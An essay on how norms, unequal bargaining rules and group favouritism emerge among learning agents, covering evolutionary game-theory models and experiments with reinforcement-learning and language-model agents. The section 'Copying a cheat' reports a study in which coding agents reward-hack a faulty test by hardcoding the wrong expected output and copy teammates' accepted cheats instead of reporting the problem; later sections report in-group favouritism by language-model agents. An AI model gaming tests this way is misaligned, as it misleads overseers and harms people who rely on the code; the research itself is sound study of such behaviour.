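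Their model separates two effects of a rule. An agent that follows the rule earns s(x − t) more than one that doesn't, where x is the share of its group that follows the rule, t is the share at which following starts to pay, and s sets the size of the effect. Everyone in the group also gains gx, whether or not they follow the rule. Within a group, this shared benefit doesn't affect which behaviour earns more, so it cannot help the rule take hold. It matters only when agents compare themselves with members of another group, where x may differ.

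The groups must therefore stay different long enough to compete. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 agents. Half the groups began with one rule and half with the other, and agents compared themselves with someone from another group 2 per cent of the time. When earnings had little influence on whom agents copied, the share of variation that lay between groups fell from 1 to about 0.2. When earnings had a strong influence, it stayed at about 0.8. Neither rule benefited the group in these runs, so they show that differences between groups can last, but not that the better rule wins.

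Lehmann, Feldman and other critics built models in which agents adapt only weakly to local payoffs, or in which groups mix completely every generation. In these models, differences between groups fade, and cultural transmission can even make altruism harder to sustain. Boyd and colleagues reply that the question is which assumptions fit real societies. They point to evidence that new customs often spread through a group in less than a generation.

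AI agents may not meet these requirements. If one firm runs all the agents on a server, there may be no rival group to learn from. If every firm uses the same model, or constantly moves agents between groups, the groups may never differ for long.

The comparison also has to be between whole groups. Each of the ten agents that copy their messages to everyone earns −11, while one that stops alone earns −18. A firm that ranks the agents within this group will keep the ones that follow the harmful rule. Competition between groups would correct this, but it rewards whatever benefits the group, even if it harms outsiders. Sellers who keep their prices high together may earn more than sellers who don't, so other groups may copy them.

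### A taboo on a harmless berry

A rule that achieves nothing directly can still change how well a group does. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated this with reinforcement learners that collected berries. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, eight of which played in each 1,000-step episode.

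The berries came in 24 colours, one of them poisonous, and were worth 4 points each. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it had little chance of working out which one had poisoned it.

Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fired lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In two of the three versions of the game, some berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour on the other agents' screens but not on its own. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

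| Taboo berries | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | Agents did not learn to avoid the poison |
| The poisonous berry | Agents learned to avoid the poison, and the group ended up earning more than with no taboo |
| The poisonous berry and a harmless one | Agents learned to avoid the poison faster, and the group earned the most during the middle of training |

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two, and compared their total points in ten successive periods. The populations with two taboos did better in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The advantage in the fourth and fifth remained statistically significant after a correction for the ten comparisons.

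The extra taboo directly lowered the group's score, because agents passed up a good berry and each successful punishment removed 20 points overall. But it also led to more violations early in training, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment became quick and reliable, agents learned to avoid the taboo berries, including the poisonous one.

Tests of single agents support this explanation. Köster and colleagues put each agent in an empty room with either one berry or one marked agent. Agents from the populations with two taboos punished the marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more. In the populations with one taboo, more punishment early in training correlated with less time spent poisoned later (−0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be chance in a sample of 15.

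The harmless berries differed only in colour, so any of the 23 should have worked equally well as the second taboo. If a group picked one at random, O'Connor's measure would give about 4.5 bits. Yet having a second taboo affected how much the whole group earned.

Köster and colleagues argue that skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another, while agents have to learn to obey each rule separately. Practice at enforcing a pointless rule should therefore make a group better at enforcing other rules, including harmful ones. The agents had little means of telling the two taboos apart, because breaking either one exposed them to the same loss of 35 points.

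The experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the result explains how a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce rules, but not why a group would adopt such a rule or start punishing.

### Copying a cheat

Behaviour can also spread by imitation, without punishment for agents that refuse to join in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent could obey and fail the test, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the test expected. Cheating this way is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

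Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of the agents used the model GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated.

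The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Agents therefore did not need an example to copy before they started cheating. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

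Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it. When an extra line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why the label makes such a difference. They may also learn a working method from a teammate's code, which would explain why many copied cheats that were recorded as rejected. Agents could also tell from the label what would succeed, so copying an accepted cheat is close to copying whoever earns the most. Unlike an agent in a naming game, a cheating agent gains nothing from matching its teammates, because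 its code passes the faulty test whatever they do. The harm falls on anyone who later relies on the code.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11 per cent of the remaining agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

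Copying does not explain every case of cheating. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised the cheating rate from 0 to 14 per cent.

It is less clear that imitation alone would keep cheating in place. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit seems to depend heavily on what remains in an agent's context, so a permanent shared record could make it last much longer.

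Warnings from honest agents worked best before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they could see an accepted cheat. A check for this kind of contagion therefore has to use the models that will be deployed and show them each other's work.

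### Enforcement in a shared fishery

Punishment and imitation can also have opposite effects. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues simulated groups that shared a stock of fish. The stock regrew between rounds, but overfishing would destroy it. Each round, agents chose how hard to fish and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They also saw how some of their peers had done and voted on a rule for the group. They had no payoff table, so they had to learn the consequences of their choices from experience.

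Gupta and colleagues first used simple programmed agents, which could punish any agent that caught more than the group's limit. When the experimenters switched off punishment at step 15, the stock ran out sooner.

They then ran groups with seven language models. These agents judged for themselves whom to punish, and each run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved. When fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30.

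Among the smaller models, groups that began selfish often outlasted those that began altruistic, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to survive. A norm of restraint that protects a slow-growing stock can therefore harm the agents that follow it when fish are plentiful, and agents may keep following it after conditions change.

Gupta and colleagues also removed imitation, voting or both from groups running three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only imitation lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. Groups that began selfish and could only vote lasted 38. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents that can see their peers' results may copy whoever has just caught the most, even though this endangers the stock. Voting lets agents choose a rule for its effect on the whole group.

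All these language-model groups could still punish, so the evidence that cooperation fades without punishment comes only from the programmed agents. Each combination of model, starting attitude and growth rate had only ten runs. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 17 rounds, compared with 32 for groups of the other two models.

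## How group labels lead to unequal shares

Punishment can sustain a rule that leaves every agent worse off, but an unequal rule can last without punishment, because the agents with the smaller share would often get nothing if they alone asked for more. Whether such a rule arises depends heavily on whether agents can tell one another apart. The demand game, a simple model of bargaining that John Nash introduced in 1950, shows why.

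### Dividing ten units

Suppose two agents buy storage for different firms and can save 10 units between them by placing a joint order. Each states how much of the saving it wants without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the order falls through and neither gets anything. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, use a version with three possible demands:

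| | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Agent demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, such as 5 and 5 or 6 and 4. An agent that then lowers its demand gets less, and one that raises it gets nothing.

Now suppose a large population of agents that all look alike plays this game in random pairs. "Always demand 5" is evolutionarily stable, since if everyone else demands 5, a newcomer earns only 4 by demanding 4 and nothing by demanding 6. Neither of the other demands is stable on its own. If everyone demands 4, a newcomer can demand 6 and get it. If everyone demands 6, they all earn nothing, and a newcomer can earn 4 by demanding 4.

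A mixture of agents that demand 4 and agents that demand 6 can last, though. An agent that demands 4 always succeeds, so it earns 4. An agent that demands 6 succeeds only against those that demand 4, so if they make up a share p of the population, it earns 6p on average. The two do equally well when p is two thirds. If more than a third of the population demands 6, those agents earn less than 4 on average and become rarer, and if less than a third does, they earn more than 4 and become more common. An agent that demands 5 also succeeds only against those that demand 4, so when p is two thirds it averages 3.33 and cannot spread.

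Everyone in this mixture averages 4, although there is enough for 5 each. In four meetings out of nine, both agents demand 4 and leave 2 units unclaimed. In one out of nine, both demand 6 and get nothing.

Under the replicator dynamics, a population's starting mix determines which outcome it reaches. If the three demands start out equally common, agents demanding 6 earn an average of 2 and decline fastest. Once they make up less than a fifth of the population, agents demanding 5 earn more than those demanding 4, and eventually everyone demands 5. If instead 60 per cent start out demanding 4, 5 per cent demanding 5 and 35 per cent demanding 6, agents demanding 5 earn the least and disappear, leaving the mixture of 4s and 6s.

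### Skyrms on the origin of fair division

In a 1996 book, Brian Skyrms used a game like this to explain why people so readily split things equally. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes his model, in which agents can demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. More starting points led to equal division than to any other outcome, but a substantial share led to a mixture in which half the agents demanded a third and half demanded two thirds.

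Skyrms then dropped the assumption that agents meet at random. If a share p of the population uses some strategy, an agent with that strategy now meets its own kind with probability

p + e(1 − p),

where e measures how strongly like meets like. When e was 0.2, the mixture practically vanished, and almost every starting point led to equal division. Skyrms called the result, with a "perhaps", "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice".

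In the ten-unit game, when e is 0.2, agents that demand 6 meet each other more often, so they do as well as agents that demand 4 only if those agents make up 83 per cent of the population. A newcomer that demands 5 meets its own kind a fifth of the time and an agent that demands 4 two thirds of the time. It averages 4.33 units, more than the average of 4 in the existing population, so equal division can spread. This requires e to be above about 0.13.

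D'Arms and colleagues question why agents would tend to meet others that make the same demand. Agents that demand half benefit from seeking each other out. Those that demand a third always get their share, whomever they meet. Those that demand two thirds get nothing from each other, so they do best to avoid their own kind. When D'Arms and colleagues ran simulations in which only the agents demanding half sought their own kind, the mixture returned. In the ten-unit game, the 5s would then average only 3.67 against the mixture and could not spread.

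Letting the greediest agents avoid each other enlarged the mixture's basin of attraction by about 67 per cent. Lowering the payoffs of agents that were choosy about partners enlarged it by roughly another 13 per cent. These results show that who can choose their partners matters a good deal, whereas Skyrms had argued that equal division is so stable that the details of the process hardly matter. If a marketplace lets AI agents pick whom they deal with, greedy agents may learn to find modest ones.

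Other changes to the model make equal division more likely. In *Bargaining with neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999), agents on a grid bargain with those next to them and imitate successful neighbours. They almost always reach equal division, very quickly. In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, Skyrms also reports that populations became much more likely to reach the equal split when each agent could send one of three meaningless signals before bargaining. A strategy in that model specifies which signal to send and what to demand after each signal received, which gives 81 strategies.

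D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that real life often has the structure of this game, in which each side makes one final demand and a referee takes everything if the demands are too high. They accept that the game could represent partners who must agree on shares before they can seize an opportunity, or whose prize spoils while they argue. But such partners usually know each other, which is another reason to doubt that they meet at random. AI agents that can make several offers before a deadline fit the model only loosely, though they too get nothing if the deadline passes without a deal.

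### Explaining a fair rule and justifying it

Even a complete explanation of why people or agents divide things equally would not settle whether they ought to. Skyrms accepts this, writing that neither an evolutionary theory of the social contract nor traditional theories establish what anyone ought to do or agree to.

Demanding half is also different from having an idea of justice, and D'Arms and colleagues express substantial doubts about the connection between the two. An agent in the model demands 5 because that demand has done well, and it would demand 6 just as readily if that did better. Cochran and O'Connor note that most accounts of norms require people to believe they ought to follow the pattern, and simple models like these include no such belief. Critics also complain that evolutionary models of morality never specify what they are meant to explain. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary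 Game Theory Can Model*, responds by choosing one conception of morality and building a model to fit it.

The mixture of 4s and 6s is another reason not to treat an explanation of how a rule emerged as a justification for it. The mixture arises by the same learning process as the equal split, and from some starting points it is the only expected outcome. If emerging in this way made a rule right, the mixture would be right too. Defending the equal split therefore requires a different reason, such as that the two buyers contributed equally to the saving.

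### What a meaningless tag changes

A tag is a visible label on an agent that other agents can take into account. Suppose half of the buying agents have red tags and half have blue tags, and the colors are unrelated to how the agents work or what they contribute. An agent can now learn to make one demand of red partners and another of blue partners.

Group labels make a new kind of rule possible, in which blue agents demand 6 from red ones and red agents demand 4 from blue ones. No agent can gain by departing from this rule if the others follow it. A red agent that demands 5 from a blue one gets nothing instead of 4, and a blue agent that demands 5 from a red one gets 5 instead of 6. The opposite rule, in which red agents get 6, is stable for the same reason, and so is an equal split between the groups.

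Without tags, a whole population could not follow a 6–4 rule, because two identical agents could not tell which of them should demand 6. When agents from different groups meet, they can use their tags to decide. Their demands then add up to the full 10, so they average 5 each, compared with 4 in the mixture. The equal and unequal rules both solve the coordination problem completely and differ only in how they divide the total.

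Under an unequal rule, one group always gets less, but which group is arbitrary, as in the earlier example of deals between agents with red and blue labels. If the red agents get less, they receive 1 unit less than under an equal split, but at least as much as their average in the mixture.

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed how such rules can develop from random beginnings. Its agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. As in Young's earlier model, they usually chose the best reply to recent play and occasionally made mistakes. But here each agent remembered the demands of its own partners, and kept a separate memory for each tag.

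They ran the model several times with 50 dark and 50 light agents, each of which remembered 20 demands. The runs differed only in their random starting memories and later luck:

| Between the groups | Within the groups | Periods elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Equal split in both | 150 |
| Equal split | Equal split among dark agents, conflict among light ones | 150 |
| Dark agents get 70, light agents 30 | Equal split in both | 225 |
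| Dark agents dominate | Equal split among dark agents, conflict among light ones | 260 |

In the third run, dark agents had learned that light ones would accept 30, and light agents had learned that dark ones would insist on 70. Both expectations were correct, and the agents reinforced them by acting on them. The fourth run was worse for the light agents, who made low demands of dark agents and also wasted part of what they could have divided among themselves.

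Axtell and colleagues report that the equal split is the most stable outcome in the very long run, if agents have long enough memories and rarely make mistakes. The payoffs in their model suggest why. If each agent remembers ten meetings with the other group, three mistaken demands for 50 by light agents are enough to make 50 the better demand for a dark agent under the unequal rule. Under the equal rule, an agent has no reason to retreat to 30 until it has met at least four mistaken demands for 70.

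But the move to equality can take too long to matter. Even with only ten agents of each kind, a memory of ten demands and mistakes in a tenth of choices, the population moved from the last kind of outcome in the table to equality so rarely that Axtell and colleagues could not study these moves systematically. In a population of similar size without tags, conflict typically gave way to equality after thousands of periods.

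An unequal split can be fair if one side did more of the work, so Cochran and O'Connor added a first stage in which two agents divide the labour. Each chooses to shirk, work or toil, and keeps free time worth 6, 5 or 4. If together they do enough work, they produce 10 units and divide them as before. The game has nine equilibria between the groups. In three, rewards match contributions and each agent's total is 10, either because both do the same amount of work or because the one that toils takes 6 units. In the other six, one group ends up with 11 or 12 and the other with 9 or 8. In most of the models Cochran and O'Connor tested, the unfair outcomes were much more likely. Letting agents base their demands on how much work their partner had done made little difference.

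These results also bear on Robert Nozick's theory that a distribution of wealth is just if it came about through just steps. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, notes that agents in these models make and change their demands freely, so the steps are arguably just. Yet one group ends up with less only because of accidents early in the process. A defender of Nozick could reply that the steps were unjust because agents treated each other differently based on an irrelevant tag. But then justice depends on which considerations agents may act on, as well as whether they act freely.

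### Better fallback options

In the models so far, both agents get nothing if they fail to reach a deal. In practice, one of them often has something to fall back on, such as a second supplier. Nash treated such differences as a form of bargaining power. In his account, one party could also create bargaining power by threatening to harm the other if talks failed. O'Connor mentions economic models of the household in which women have worse fallback options than men because they would be poorer and have weaker legal rights after a divorce.

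The effect shows up before the groups have learned anything about each other. Suppose an agent's partner is equally likely to make each of the three demands. The table gives the agent's average payoff when a failed deal leaves it with 0 or with 3.

| Agent's demand | Fallback of 0 | Fallback of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |

An agent with no fallback does best to start with the safe demand of 4. An agent with a fallback of 3 does best to demand 5 and loses nothing by demanding 6 instead of 4. If blue agents have the better fallback, red agents will tend to learn to demand 4 first, and blue agents can then learn to demand 6. In simulations by O'Connor and Justin Bruner, the group with the better fallback got the larger share more often, and the effect grew with the difference between the groups. The group with the worse fallback still got the larger share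 in some runs, because early luck also matters.

An unequal rule is also harder to overturn when the favored group has a good fallback. When neither side has a fallback, blue agents do better to switch from 6 to 5 once more than a sixth of red agents hold out for 5. A committed minority of red agents could therefore overturn the rule, although each would lose 4 units in every meeting until blue agents gave way. If blue agents have a fallback of 3, the minority must exceed a third. If blue agents had this fallback but were the ones getting 4, each could hold out for 5 and lose only 1 unit per meeting.

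O'Connor likewise argues that urging people to be less biased may achieve little social change, because someone in a disadvantaged group who asks for more on their own does worse. Enough people have to change their demands to make the other group's old demand unprofitable. O'Connor suggests that giving disadvantaged groups places to coordinate may help, and that redistributing wealth will probably do more than training against bias.

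A whole group can gain an advantage even if only some of its members have a strong fallback. O'Connor describes simulations with Travis LaCroix in which agents that had learned to give way to a group's powerful members also gave way to the others, because all members had the same tag. Advantages can also accumulate. In another of O'Connor's models, a group that got more in one period had a better fallback in the next, and one of the two groups always ended up permanently ahead.

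Agents from different firms could end up with unequal shares in the same way. If a large firm's agents can usually find another supplier, other agents in the market may learn to accept less from any agent that carries the firm's name. A small subsidiary would then get better terms even if it had no other supplier, and the extra profits could pay for still better alternatives.

### The disadvantage of being few

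The smaller group may end up with less even if both groups have equal fallbacks. Bruner (2019), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, found this effect in models where the groups differ only in size and no agent is prejudiced.

Suppose 90 blue agents and 10 red ones meet at random. About 91 per cent of a red agent's meetings are with blue agents, but only 10 per cent of a blue agent's meetings are with red ones. Red agents therefore learn to deal with blue ones about nine times as fast as blue agents learn to deal with red ones. While demands are still mixed, an agent without a fallback does best by demanding 4, as the table above shows, and red agents settle on this first. By the time blue agents have learned much about red ones, most red agents are demanding 4, so blue agents do best by demanding 6 from them.

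Biologists had already found that a slowly evolving species can gain at the expense of a faster-evolving one, which they call the Red King effect. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

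O'Connor tested the effect in simulations with agents much like those of Axtell and colleagues. It appeared when the lowest of the three demands was 3, 4 or 4.5, and was strongest when that demand was close to an equal share. The effect reversed when the lowest demand was 1 or 2. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, for example, demanding 8 from an unpredictable partner averages 2.67, which is more than the 2 guaranteed by the lowest demand, so learning quickly makes a group more aggressive in such games. The reversal was weak, however, because groups playing this version usually settled on an equal split.

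Several realistic changes made things worse for the minority. When agents were risk-averse, preferring a secure small amount to the chance of a larger one, the reversed effect turned back into a disadvantage for the minority. The same happened when agents tended to open with the highest demand on first meeting the other group. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90 per cent, the majority got the larger share in about 20 per cent of runs without this tendency and in about 85 per cent when it was strongest. If agents brought discriminatory habits to their first meetings, minority members adapted to those as well.

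Group size matters because it affects how quickly each side changes its behaviour, and other differences can have the same effect. O'Connor cites a model by Peyton Young in which agents from one group can draw on a longer record of past deals, so they change their demands less readily and tend to get more. For AI agents, memory length is a design choice. If one firm's agents consult thousands of past deals while another's see only the last five, the second firm's agents will react to every run of tough offers and may learn to accept less.

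Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested for the effect in people. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports 14 trials with a total of 112 participants, who were divided into groups and played a bargaining game repeatedly. Members of minority groups received less than members of majority groups, a statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that there is some reason to think the effect occurs in real human groups. The result matches the theory's prediction, but a difference in earnings alone does not establish that faster learning caused it.

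Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, is more sceptical of these models, which researchers have used to explain sexist and racist discrimination in academic collaborations. He considers three defences of this use: the models resemble the real situation, experiments confirm them, or they at least show how discrimination could arise. He argues that none gives the models strong support. This objection is weaker for simple learning agents, since a designer can build them to learn exactly as the model assumes. It still applies to language models, whose choices may depend on training text about the groups involved.

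The direction of the effect also depends on the kind of conflict. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) studied coercive bargaining, in which agents can fight over a resource. They found that majorities gain the advantage when the stakes of conflict are high. Predicting which group of agents will lose out therefore requires knowing the payoffs as well as the group sizes.

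### Disrupting the conditions for inequality

O'Connor identifies three conditions that are together enough for this kind of inequality to emerge: agents recognise group membership, vary their behaviour according to it, and learn to do what benefits themselves. Most human societies meet all three, so O'Connor expects inequality to keep returning after each attempt to remove it. Designers of AI agents have more control over these conditions. They will rarely want to give up learning, which is usually the reason for using such agents, but they can often change what an agent can infer about its partner from a tag.

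O'Connor describes models by Popa and colleagues in which unfair rules cannot last because agents can adopt the tags of others. Suppose blue agents demand 6 out of 10 from red agents but split equally with other blue agents. A red agent that adopts a blue tag and learns to demand 5 from blue partners will get 5 instead of 4. As more red agents do this, partners can predict less from a blue tag. Eventually the population is back to the game without tags, in which a 6–4 rule is impossible.

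The disadvantaged red agents gain by blending in, so the unequal rule can break down only if they are able to copy the blue agents' tag. If only the advantaged blue agents can change tags, they will switch to whichever tag distinguishes them from red agents, because they gain by standing out, and the rule will survive. O'Connor gives a historical parallel in sumptuary laws, some of which prevented members of oppressed racial groups from dressing like members of privileged ones.

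Partners can also misread tags that nobody has changed. Popa and colleagues found that the harder it is to identify an agent's group, the less likely unfairness is to evolve. In the ten-unit game, the effect depends heavily on whose tags partners misread. Suppose the two groups are equally large, neither has a fallback, and every agent demands 5 from partners that appear to be in its own group. When partners appear to be in the other group, blue agents demand 6 and red agents demand 4.

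If agents mistake a blue partner for a red one 10 per cent of the time, a blue agent takes a risk by demanding 6 from a partner that looks red. That partner may be blue, or it may be a red agent that has mistaken the blue agent for red. The demand succeeds 82 per cent of the time and earns 4.91 on average, while a demand for 5 succeeds 99 per cent of the time and earns 4.95. Blue agents therefore do better to demand 5, and the unequal rule breaks down. If agents instead misread only red partners, the rule can survive unless they misread them more than two thirds of the time, because red agents still recognise blue ones and give way to them.

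When tags are fixed but unreliable, the advantaged group depends most on partners recognising its own members. A better fallback reduces the loss from each mistake. If blue agents have a fallback of 3, the rule can last until partners misread them about 22 per cent of the time. These figures apply to a rule that agents already follow. Smaller error rates may be enough to make a new rule less likely to develop.

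Powerful groups benefit from tags that are clear and hard to change. O'Connor reports that in models by Liam Kofi Bright and colleagues, such groups learn to pay attention to these features. The researchers offer this as part of an explanation of why race became a basis for oppression. A verified signature that names an agent's owner would be a tag of this kind. It helps establish who is responsible when an agent causes harm, but it also lets every other agent treat that owner's agents differently. An operator could keep the signature in its own records and hide it from agents while they bargain. It would need the records to check whether one owner's agents were receiving less. It would also need to check whether agents were identifying the owner in some other way, such as by the wording of an offer.

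### Those who cannot make their resentment felt

Blue agents need the consent of red agents in the demand game, however badly red agents do. A blue agent gets 6 only if its partner settles for 4, so red agents can force a change if enough of them hold out. David Hume considered a group without this power in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among human beings but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought people would be obliged out of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and that the creatures could have no right to property.

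This follows from Hume's view of where justice comes from. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, Hume describes respect for possessions as a convention that grows gradually as people experience the inconvenience of breaking it. If taking from a creature never inconveniences the taker, no one will learn from experience to stop.

The demand game has a version of the same result. If blue agents have a fallback of d, where d is less than 5, they do better to lower their demand from 6 to 5 once the share of red agents holding out for 5 exceeds

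1/(6 − d).

When the fallback is 0, blue agents gain by agreeing to an equal split only if more than a sixth of red agents hold out for one. When the fallback is 3, more than a third must hold out. When it reaches 5, blue agents gain nothing by agreeing even if every red agent holds out, so they no longer have any reason to take red agents' demands into account as they learn.

Hume thought human beings stood in this position towards animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to imagine they stood in the same position towards the native peoples of the Americas, and to abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them. O'Connor makes a related point about the philosopher Charles Mills, who described a "racial contract" among white people that excluded everyone else. Models in which both groups bargain freely do not represent that history, because the excluded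 people had no part in making the contract.

Hume thought morality involved more than self-interest. As *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* explains, he held that sympathy with the public interest leads people to approve of those who follow the conventions of justice and to disapprove of those who break them. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no such sympathy. If a rule between two of these agents harms an outsider who cannot affect their rewards, nothing in their learning will lead them to change it, however great the harm.

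## Favouritism and exclusion in experiments with AI agents

In the bargaining models, a meaningless tag leads to unequal shares because agents learn which demands succeed with which partners. Language-model agents often favour partners with their own label even when they gain nothing by it. Henri Tajfel and colleagues found the same favouritism in people in 1971, when participants assigned to arbitrary groups gave more to members of their own group. Several researchers have adapted this design, known as a minimal-group experiment, for AI agents.

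### Who receives each action

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran simulated communities of 20 agents for 500 turns. Half the agents had the label Kappa and half had Tilon, both invented for the experiment. On each turn, a program paired an agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip about a third agent, criticise, or offer an alliance.

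Each agent had a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and criticism lowered it by 0.15. Agents saw their own trust scores. Their instructions set no goal and did not mention groups.

Lee tested six fairly small open models, running each 20 times per condition, and measured bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. When agents could not see their partners' labels, the average bias was below 0.008 for every model. When they could, it ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. Even when each prompt showed only the labels of the agent and its current partner, between a third and four fifths of the increase in bias remained.

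When labels were visible, Gemma agents stayed neutral about 12 percentage points more often with the other group than with their own, and gave more of their compliments to their own group. Counting actions without separating them by the target's group would have missed this bias. Agents did not criticise or gossip more when labels were visible, and for Gemma no action's overall share changed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

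Suppose an agent meets both groups equally often, and compliments 75 per cent of partners from its own group and 63 per cent of the others. Its log would contain compliments in 69 per cent of turns, the same as if it complimented 69 per cent of each group. Someone reading the log would find the difference only by sorting the actions by recipient.

The gap in trust was still growing after 500 turns, and Lee expects longer deployments to produce larger gaps. But the gap would have grown even if agents never became more biased. On average, the action a Qwen3 agent chose raised trust by 0.054 more when its partner was from its own group. Each pair met about 2.6 times, so a constant difference of that size would produce a gap of about 0.14. The observed gap was 0.10, probably because trust could not rise above 1. These results therefore don't establish whether the agents learned to favour their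 own group or responded to the labels in the same way throughout.

Agents with one label did no worse overall than agents with the other, because the two groups were equal in size and each favoured its own members. Among agents running the Falcon model, average trust was 0.67 without labels. With labels, it stayed at 0.67 within each group but fell to 0.62 between groups, so neither group benefited from the labels.

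If the groups differed in size, the same habit would put the smaller one at a disadvantage. If three agents have one label and nine have the other, an agent in the smaller group can expect favourable treatment from 2 of its 11 possible partners, while an agent in the larger group can expect it from 8.

### Separating the label from the history

An agent that sees labels for hundreds of turns also sees how labelled agents treat one another. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separated the influence of the labels from the influence of this treatment in experiments with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

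Each community usually had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents involved received a record of each allocation, including the group names. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with no memory of its previous answers. The decisions came in matched pairs, and the two in each pair differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see its record of the ten rounds.

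Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gave to the other candidate. The label effect is the increase in favouritism when an agent without a history sees the labels. The history effect is the further increase when an agent also sees its record.

In one version of the task, agents had to give away all ten points. In the other, they could keep some, so each point they gave away was one they could have kept.

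| Model | Label effect, free giving | Label effect, costly giving | History effect, free giving | History effect, costly giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

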